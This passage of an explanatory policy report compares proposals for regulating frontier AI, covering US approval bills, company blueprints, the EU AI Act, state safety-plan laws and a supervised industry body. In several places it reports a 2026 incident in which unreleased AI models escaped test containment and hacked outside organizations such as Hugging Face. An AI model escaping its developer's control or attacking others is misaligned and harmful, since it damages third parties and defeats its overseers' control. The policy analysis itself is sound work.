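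The charter would cover much more than catastrophic risk. No company could own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The threat of losing its charter would give a company reason to behave well between releases. However, a vote in Congress is a poor way to judge technical safety, and members could use it to punish a company whose politics they disliked. Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which companies would need a charter.

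### What companies propose

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June 2026, and Khan, a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology think tank, annotated it provision by provision. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

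A compulsory evaluation has some value even if the agency cannot block a model. Officials would learn what the model could do, and a developer that ignored an alarming result would find it harder to defend itself in court. But Khan points out that the requirement would only have force if CAISI could keep up with every release. The blueprint would also displace state laws, perhaps before CAISI had working methods for the evaluations meant to replace them.

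Anthropic has changed its position more than once. In June it proposed a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. By October it was circulating a draft bill with a much narrower power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

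The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would again let government block models it judged unsafe.

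### The cost of mistakes

A regulator with the power to block models could block more safe ones than dangerous ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose developers want to release 20 frontier models, one of which is dangerous. The regulator's test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. On average, the regulator blocks 0.8 dangerous models (80 per cent of one) and 1.9 safe models (10 per cent of 19). More than two-thirds of the models it blocks are therefore safe, and the dangerous model still has a 20 per cent chance of being released.

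The test may still be worth using. It blocks about 2.4 safe models for each dangerous one, so it does more good than harm if a dangerous release would cost more than 2.4 times as much as wrongly blocking a safe model. If wrongly blocking a model costs $1 billion in delay, that threshold is about $2.4 billion, and a serious epidemic would cost far more.

The answer changes if dangerous models are rarer. If only one model in 200 is dangerous, the same test would block about 25 safe models for each dangerous one. This is a good reason to require approval only for the few most capable models.

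The regulator could also give every flagged model a second test. If the second test were as accurate as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, the average number of safe models blocked would fall from 1.9 to about 0.2. But a dangerous model would get two chances to pass, so its chance of release would rise from 20 to 36 per cent. In practice the two tests might make some of the same mistakes, and the second would then help less. Nobody knows the error rates of tests on frontier models, so a regulator would have to estimate them and publish its reasoning.

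### Delay

Critics say an approval agency will be too cautious. The public blames officials for a dangerous product they approved, but rarely notices people who suffered because a good product came late. During the AIDS epidemic, patients protested that the FDA was keeping promising drugs from the dying, and the agency created faster routes to approval. Delaying an AI model could also lead to deaths if doctors or vaccine researchers would have used it, and a company defending a hospital's network might need the model before attackers got something similar.

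A deadline limits the delay, but its effect on safety depends on what happens when the time runs out. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. If the government failed to finish in time, the developer could release the model. Congress abandoned this rule for drugs in 1962. The rule is especially risky for AI, because several developers might submit models in the same month and overwhelm a small staff.

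Drug regulation suggests a compromise. A company can begin a small human trial if the FDA does not object, but it needs the FDA's explicit approval to sell the drug. Similarly, an AI regulator could let a developer offer a model to a small group of vetted customers if it did not object within 30 days, and require explicit approval for general release. A hospital's security team could then start using the model while the tests continued.

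### Incumbents' advantage

Requiring approval could protect the largest companies from competition. Khan describes compulsory audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. The delay may hurt a start-up more than the fee, since a company that can spend $100 million on training can probably afford an examination. An established developer can keep selling its last approved model during a review, while a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

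Supporters can reduce this burden by setting a high threshold, paying for the tests with public funds and reviewing a company's first model quickly. The largest developers may also no longer see licensing as an advantage. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, but its 2026 blueprint would give the evaluator no power to block a release.

### Gates that come too late

A check before release does not address harm that a model causes while it is still internal to the company. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, began in a structured test with a model that OpenAI had not released. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others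 and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not have covered the intrusion.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement has a similar gap. The SAFE draft goes further because evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. Amodei would require a risk assessment before training starts, and suggests that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

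Each check made before a model goes on sale has its own limits. Before training, an assessor can examine the company's security and its plans for stopping, but there is no model to test yet. A regulator that blocks a finished model must also make sure the company guards it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies. If he is right, a foreign government could obtain a model that never went on sale.

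### Where the agency should sit

All three main bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. CAISI is already there, so the regulator could start work sooner than a new agency with no staff. But Commerce also exists to promote American business, and a regulator inside it would have to block products that other officials there wanted sold abroad. The United States tried a similar arrangement with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, after years of complaints that promotion came first.

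Other proposals would use agencies with more experience of secrets and weapons. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put compulsory testing in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so it has scientists who can judge classified dangers. The NSA, which would conduct the reviews under Gottheimer's bill, has similar expertise in hacking. But a spy agency has an interest in keeping dangerous abilities for its own use, and it could not easily explain its decisions to the public. Lieu's bill would give the shutdown power to Homeland Security, which helps protect power grids and water systems.

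A new independent agency could be free of these other missions. The authority Jayapal proposes would raise its own money from charter fees, so it would depend less on annual budgets. But a new agency would need time to find staff and premises.

Government could separate testing from the decision to block. ARI would allow a group of agencies led by the Commerce Department to share the testing. For example, the Energy Department could test whether a model helps with weapons and the NSA could test it for hacking, while a single regulator decided whether to block it. This would bring in experts quickly and leave one official answerable for the result. Congress could start with CAISI and later move the power to block to an independent agency, provided the first statute set out the criteria for blocking so that they survived the move.

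### What the November elections change

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Senator Maria Cantwell could now chair the Senate Commerce Committee. In October she proposed federal safety standards and independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January and wants his shutdown bill passed before then. Bills not passed before the current Congress ends in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

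The new Democratic majorities cannot pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. The SAFE draft has one Republican sponsor. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that Democrats will press for frontier safety rules but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

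Wiblin thinks measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection could win enough Republican votes to override a veto, and that Congress might attach other provisions to bills it has to pass. Approval before release would be harder to enact that way, because it would let courts review a process that the White House now controls informally.

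## The case for holding developers to their own safety plans and to technical standards

Legislators have found it easier to hold developers to their own safety plans than to require approval before release. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that hold developers to their plans, and the European Union's AI Act does much the same for the most capable models. These laws are all forms of management-based regulation.

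Supporters argue that officials cannot yet specify a safe way to train a frontier model or measure most of the harm it might do. A developer doesn't know everything either, but it has the training records, the test results and the engineers who built the model. It can also revise a plan in weeks, while an agency may need years to revise a rule.

*Management-Based Regulation* adds that a duty to plan makes a company look for problems it would not otherwise have paid to study. Massachusetts, for example, required companies that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but did not require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 per cent of the facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they identified, presumably because many of these saved money. A frontier developer might likewise find that better security protects its business as well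 as the public. It has less reason to carry out planned steps that only cost it money, such as delaying a release.

### When a company will keep to its plan

In Coglianese and Lazer's simple model of these incentives, a company carries out a plan only if doing so costs less than the penalty it expects for not doing so. The expected penalty is roughly the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

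Suppose a developer has promised to fix dangerous flaws before release, and fixing one would cost it $50 million in lost sales. A maximum fine of $1 million would not by itself persuade the developer to fix the flaw, even if it were certain to get caught. A fine of $600 million would, even with only a 10 per cent chance of detection, because the expected penalty would be $60 million. Lawsuits and bad publicity would add to the expected penalty in either case.

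Enforcing plans can also discourage honest planning. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a company thinks a study has a 10 per cent chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million, an expected gain of $100,000. It also thinks the study has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a problem that the regulator would make it spend $2 million to fix, an expected cost of $200,000. The company therefore does better by skipping the study. A developer could reason in the same way about testing whether its model deceives people, so the law has to require the tests as well as punish developers for breaking their plans.

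### The record in food and chemicals

Companies' safety plans can be seriously flawed, as American meat and poultry plants show. When the Department of Agriculture closely reviewed 47 plants in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant had not fully analysed its hazards. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

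Yet food became safer. After the rules took effect, the department found Salmonella 10 to 60 per cent less often, depending on the type of meat. Illnesses from seven major bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. These figures only compare before and after, so other changes may explain some of the improvement. Massachusetts likewise credits its planning law with helping to cut toxic emissions by 87 per cent during the 1990s, but many nearby states without such a law also did better than the national average.

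This is modest evidence that plans help even when many companies write them poorly, but it is less reassuring for frontier AI. Food poisoning is common enough for officials to see whether a regime is working and correct it. A regime that prevented only half of AI-assisted epidemics would also be a disaster, whereas halving the number of contaminated chickens is a success. However, the department had roughly 5,000 plants to inspect, while a frontier regulator would have only a few companies and could study every plan.

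### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The developer has to notify the European Commission, which can also designate models trained with less computing power as posing systemic risk.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also:

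- test the model, including by having people attack it;
- assess the systemic risks and reduce them;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it.

The Act does not specify which tests are enough or how much risk may remain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice answers some of these questions. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote it with comments from developers, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission endorsed it in August 2025.

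Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office. The framework defines levels of risk and explains which of them the developer will accept. Before releasing a model, the developer also sends a report on its tests, the risks that remain and its reasons for considering them acceptable. It must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The AI Office can challenge the developer's reasoning, but the developer does not need its permission to release the model.

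Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it is meeting its duties under the Act, and the Commission focuses on checking whether the company follows the Code. The Commission may also take the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show that it meets them in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused.

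### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

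etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw or recall it. The European system therefore goes beyond holding developers to their own plans, because the Commission can act against a developer that has followed its framework but left the public in danger. A company might fear such an order more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

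The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

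It is unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems that the AI Office supervises, as opposed to models, a company may ignore a "simple" request but risks a fine for a misleading reply.

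The requests followed that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked outside organizations during tests. Citing a Euronews report, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market, and OpenAI had not released one of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

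If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself. According to etailment, the Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' own accounts. Until it can evaluate models independently, it will struggle to tell whether a safety framework is careful or only well written.

### How a technical standard becomes part of the law

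The AI Act also relies on technical standards, mainly for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Providers of these systems must ensure, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standard can specify which errors to measure, how to measure them and what records to keep, so that a company can check whether it meets the requirement.

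The process starts with a formal request from the Commission to CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations that write European standards. In May 2023 the Commission requested AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards.

National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, send experts to the committee. Many work for technology companies or consultancies, which can afford to pay them for years of meetings. Consumer groups and trade unions can attend and comment but cannot vote on the final text. The national bodies vote on it after a period of public comment. The Commission then checks that the standard meets its request and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

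Once that happens, the text is a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal duties it covers. If a bank's supplier tests its lending software exactly as the standard describes, for example, an authority must assume that the software meets those duties unless the authority has evidence that it doesn't. The supplier could use another method, but it would then have to convince the authority that the method was good enough.

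The committee missed its April 2025 deadline. Companies could legally have met the high-risk duties without standards, but each would have had to guess what an authority would accept, and inspectors would have had no common test to apply. This was one reason the EU postponed the duties, most of which were due to start in August 2026. Help Net Security reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

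Independent experts, not a standards committee, wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and following it does not create a presumption of compliance. The Act treats the Code as a stopgap until harmonised standards for these models exist. A developer that follows those standards would get the presumption, so who writes them will matter more than who wrote the Code.

### The American state laws

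California's legislature first passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 because he thought it too burdensome, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025). He then convened a group of experts, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law that drew on their report. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

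SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and addresses catastrophic risks and protects its model weights. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. The law also covers unreleased models. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the developer must send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

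*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the technology law think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the three state laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same thresholds | Largely the same definition |
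| Safety plan | Public, with a yearly review | Largely the same | Largely the same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
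| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new state office overseeing developers | Attorney General |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Signed in 2026 |

These penalties are small beside the European ones. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, California's $1 million penalty is 0.005 per cent of revenue. Even if a court found several violations, a developer could still save money by breaking an expensive promise. The published framework may therefore matter more as evidence of what the company promised than as a basis for penalties. Customers, journalists and employees can compare it with what the company does, and all three states in some form require or encourage people inside the company to report problems.

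California's definition of a reportable incident also leaves a gap. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, so a model that escapes a test and hacks another company without hurting anyone may not meet that condition. The incident could still count on another ground if the model had deceived its developer to get around safety controls.

### California's case against OpenAI

In the most prominent state action so far, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The suit does not appear to depend on the new laws. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

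Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. According to the complaint, the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

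OpenAI acknowledged in July that its models had carried out the attack, and it has since published reports on what happened. Its spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The case suggests that a state can try to hold a company to its public statements about safety even without a special AI law. That is some support for publishing plans, since a written promise is easier to prove than a general impression of carefulness. But plans and promises did not prevent the attack, which happened more than six months after SB 53 took effect.

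### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The main criticism of this approach is that it lets private companies decide how much danger the public must accept. Hadfield and Clark call this a democratic deficit. They accept that government often lacks the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, but they object to letting industry make decisions about values just because those decisions take a technical form.

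SB 53 sets no limit on the risk a developer may accept. One developer might promise to withhold any model that would significantly help a trained biologist make a weapon, while another promises to withhold a model only if it could guide a complete beginner through the whole process. If both publish their plans and follow them, both could comply with the law, although the second might release a far more dangerous model. The law also gives companies some reason to promise less, because a stricter promise is easier to break.

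A standards committee faces similar choices. To write a test for hiring software, it might have to decide how much more often the software may wrongly reject women than men. A statistician can measure the difference, but how large a difference is acceptable is a political question. The experts who answer it are unelected, and some work for companies that sell the software.

Defenders can point out that American state laws let anyone read a developer's framework, and that an alarming one could persuade legislators to pass stricter rules. European standards are harder to obtain because standards bodies usually sell them. In March 2024, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled for two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, which had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission had refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial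 interests.

The Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires. There was therefore an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards. The same reasoning should help someone who wants to read a harmonised standard for hiring software and check whether an employer's system meets it. But the ruling does not give that person a vote on the standard or change who sits on the committee.

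People outside the industry also have few ways to complain about frontier models. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security. A company that builds on a model can complain about its developer, and an insider can report the developer anonymously, but a member of the public who fears that the model will help start an epidemic has no equivalent channel.

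Government would do better to set the minimum and let companies plan how to meet or exceed it. The Department of Agriculture tried this by combining food plants' own safety plans with limits on Salmonella. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled that the Salmonella limits exceeded the department's authority, partly because they measured contamination already in the meat when it reached the plant. An AI law would therefore need to give the regulator clear power to set limits. For example, the regulator could bar the release of a model that scored above a set level on a test of help with biological weapons, and leave developers to plan for dangers that nobody can yet measure.

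This would return the most important choice to public authorities for at least some dangers. The approach depends on good tests, and a developer might train its model to do well on them without making it safer. The regulator would also have to reject weak plans for the remaining dangers, which takes expertise that the food inspectors lacked. The AI Office is better placed to do this than a state attorney general, because it receives the developers' reports and can evaluate their models.

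Outside audits could supply some of the missing expertise, but only if the auditor may question the plan itself. An auditor who checks only whether a developer kept its promises would approve the lax developer in the biological weapons example. Under the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in mid-2026, licensed auditors would assess every six months whether a large developer's precautions were adequate to address catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. But unless the law or a regulator defined "adequate", the decision about acceptable risk would pass from the developer to an auditor it had hired.

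## The case for a supervised industry body

Some critics of developers' own safety plans doubt that government could write better ones. They propose that developers write and enforce binding rules for one another through a self-regulatory organization, a private body that a public agency supervises. No company could then set its own limit on risk, but people who know how frontier models work would still write the rules.

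Congress has used supervised industry bodies to regulate stockbrokers, futures traders, the electricity grid and horse racing. In 2026, the idea of using one for AI gained supporters including Google and, according to press reports, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

### How FINRA regulates brokers

Most of the proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It also licenses people who work in the industry, monitors markets for manipulation and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

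Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to FINRA, and more than 3,000 do. Compulsory membership gives FINRA much of its power, because a firm it expels loses most of its business.

Suppose a broker keeps buying and selling shares in a retired teacher's account because he earns a commission on each trade. FINRA's examiners notice the pattern in the firm's records and bring a case. A hearing panel can fine him or bar him from working for any member firm. He can appeal to a higher panel within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

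FINRA also has to send every proposed rule to the SEC, which can refuse to approve it. The SEC can change FINRA's existing rules without FINRA's consent.

### How the electricity standards became binding

Electricity companies set up the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, three years after a blackout that affected about 30 million people, to write standards for keeping the grid stable. NERC had no power to enforce them, and companies followed them voluntarily. By the late 1990s the industry wanted Congress to make the standards compulsory, but bills to do so stalled.

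On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that a utility called FirstEnergy had failed to trim. The utility's alarm software had also failed, so its operators did not realize how serious the problem was. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators found that FirstEnergy had violated several NERC standards, but NERC had no power to fine it.

In 2005 Congress provided for enforceable standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC to write them. The first standards became binding in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. NERC already had the expertise, but it gained authority only after a disaster and a statute. An AI body that began with voluntary testing could face a similar wait.

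### The proposals of 2026

Thomas, whose registry for foreign models came up earlier, proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) called for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. At first the FARO would mostly check procedures. Each developer would publish a safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check its compliance. Audits of the models themselves would begin once the FARO had adopted technical standards. The early version would therefore add little to the Illinois law, which already requires an outside audit.

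In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that developers voluntarily share each frontier model with a new standards body for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The tests would be revised perhaps every three months and would check whether a model showed signs of deception or could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories. Hassabis hoped to have it operating "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

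Three days later Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. In *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, Eastland and Cook described a regulator that would report to the SEC and let Wall Street and Silicon Valley help set the standards. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, while AI companies wanted the government to treat them more predictably after its improvised restrictions in June.

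| | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan, as reported in July | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal, but not named | SEC | A new agency in Commerce, built from CAISI |
| First duty | A published framework and a yearly audit | Voluntary sharing before release | Unclear | Compulsory tests before use or release |
| Models covered | 10²⁶ training operations at first, then a capability test | Those that reach set scores on benchmarks | Unclear | 10²⁶ training operations at first, then a capability test |
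| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear | A charge on providers of computing power |

### What became of the Bessent plan

The administration circulated a draft executive order to create the body, but the work had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a mid-September Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that three opponents of the body, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, each spoke to President Trump. They worried about who would run it and thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk had praised Hassabis's proposal in July, as Eastland and Cook reported. Trump did not agree to create the body.

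Bessent's emphasis also seemed to shift. In September he told a House committee that legal liability was the best guarantee of safety and warned against "regulatory capture" by the large laboratories, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Later that month the White House settled for a voluntary agreement with the companies.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), published on 30 October, describes the accord and a new federal task force but no industry regulator. The Bessent plan therefore appears to have been dormant in early December. It could return, because the task force has 120 days from its creation in October to report on the government's role in AI. The task force's leader, Jay Clayton, supervised FINRA as chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020 (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*).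 In Congress, however, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft both favour a public regulator.

### Why supporters prefer an industry body

Thomas expects an industry body to write better rules sooner than an agency could, because it could draw directly on knowledge that officials lack. Google adds that a private body could pay market salaries and that its staff could hold the security clearances needed to see classified information about weapons.

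The body would also have its own income from fees, whereas an agency that depends on annual appropriations can lose staff when Congress cuts its budget or fails to pass one. Thomas sees a further advantage in its board, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but would have no power to remove the governors of a private non-profit.

A supervised body could also help companies cooperate legally. Antitrust law makes rival companies wary of agreeing to delay a product, even for safety reasons. Congress could exempt safety agreements made through the body, and the supervisor could check that members weren't using them to keep prices up.

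### Who would belong and who would supervise

Thomas sets out the most detailed design. Membership would be compulsory for any organization with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The public supervisor would update this threshold, because established companies would want to set it in their own favor. The supervisor could also designate a company that had structured itself to avoid the rules. Start-ups building new frontier models would also be members and could vote on who represented the industry.

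The supervisor would approve the body's rules and budget, hear appeals and punish the body if it neglected its work. FERC has supervised NERC under its own statute for about two decades, although Fortune (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to industry bodies. Congress could give another agency the same role. The SEC knows how to supervise an industry body, but it lacks the technical experts and secure facilities to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

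Thomas would therefore divide CAISI. Its model evaluators and the staff who coordinate with other agencies would become the supervisor. They would stay in the Commerce Department but leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate companies. CAISI's work on standards would remain at the institute.

### Who would sit on the board

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board has a similar balance, with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

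To become an independent governor, a candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, and the supervisor could veto the result. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but this method also lets the industry keep out its toughest critics. On a board with seven independent governors and five from industry, any three of the industry governors could block a candidate, so the independent majority would consist entirely of people the industry had accepted.

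The small number of developers makes this problem worse. FINRA has thousands of member firms with different interests, but the United States has only about five frontier laboratories. If the members elected their representatives by simple majority, three companies voting together could fill every industry seat. This partly supports the fear that a few laboratories would dominate the body, although the executives who raised it had commercial reasons to do so. Congress could require a voting system that guarantees smaller developers a seat.

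It could also exclude industry from the board altogether. NERC's board consists of independent trustees, and the electricity companies vote on draft standards instead. This protects the board's independence, but the industry can still resist a rule it dislikes because a draft normally needs a two-thirds majority.

### Writing and enforcing the rules

An industry body has little reason to keep making rules once it has met the minimum in the statute. Thomas would let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject and set a deadline. If the body did not respond adequately, the supervisor could write the rule itself. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard, but Thomas says FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate.

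After the Hugging Face attack, for example, the supervisor might have given the body 60 days to propose a rule on isolating models during tests. Developers' engineers could have suggested controls that worked with their systems. If the body had proposed only a yearly review of network settings, the supervisor could have required continuous monitoring instead. The threat to override the body works only if the supervisor has enough experts to write a competent rule. To stop the supervisor from taking over, Thomas would limit the subjects on which it could intervene, require it to give reasons and let the body challenge it in court.

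The body's examiners would inspect every stage of a model's life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Even models meant only for the developer's internal use would have to pass safety tests, which the MONITOR Act would not require. The examiners would work separately from the people who designed the tests. They would first try to settle disputes, and a developer could appeal a formal decision to the board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court.

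The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervisor could suspend models already in use or impose large fines. Thomas expects companies to support enforcement because each wants its rivals examined. They may do so when a rule burdens some companies more than others. But when strict enforcement would delay all of them, they share an interest in leniency, so the statute would also have to require the body to enforce its rules.

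Each developer would appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the body before they could sign off on tests. The officers would form a committee that could contact the board directly. An officer under pressure to approve a model could then warn people outside the company, and could lose their licence for approving it dishonestly.

### Paying for the experts

Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at about $1 million a year. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. This would reduce each developer's influence over the budget, because none could threaten to withhold its fees. The charge would also cover foreign and open-weight models running on American computers. The statute would set a minimum and maximum charge as a percentage of spending on computing.

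Even a small charge could raise a lot of money. If customers spent $200 billion a year on the computing it covered, a 0.1 per cent charge would raise $200 million, enough to pay 200 such engineers.

Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. In the meantime, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement with protection from antitrust claims. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from developers that followed the resulting standards.

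### Whether a public agency could have the same advantages

Thomas concedes that Congress could give a public regulator industry funding, high pay and faster rulemaking. But he argues that it has never done so, while it has repeatedly given these features to industry bodies.

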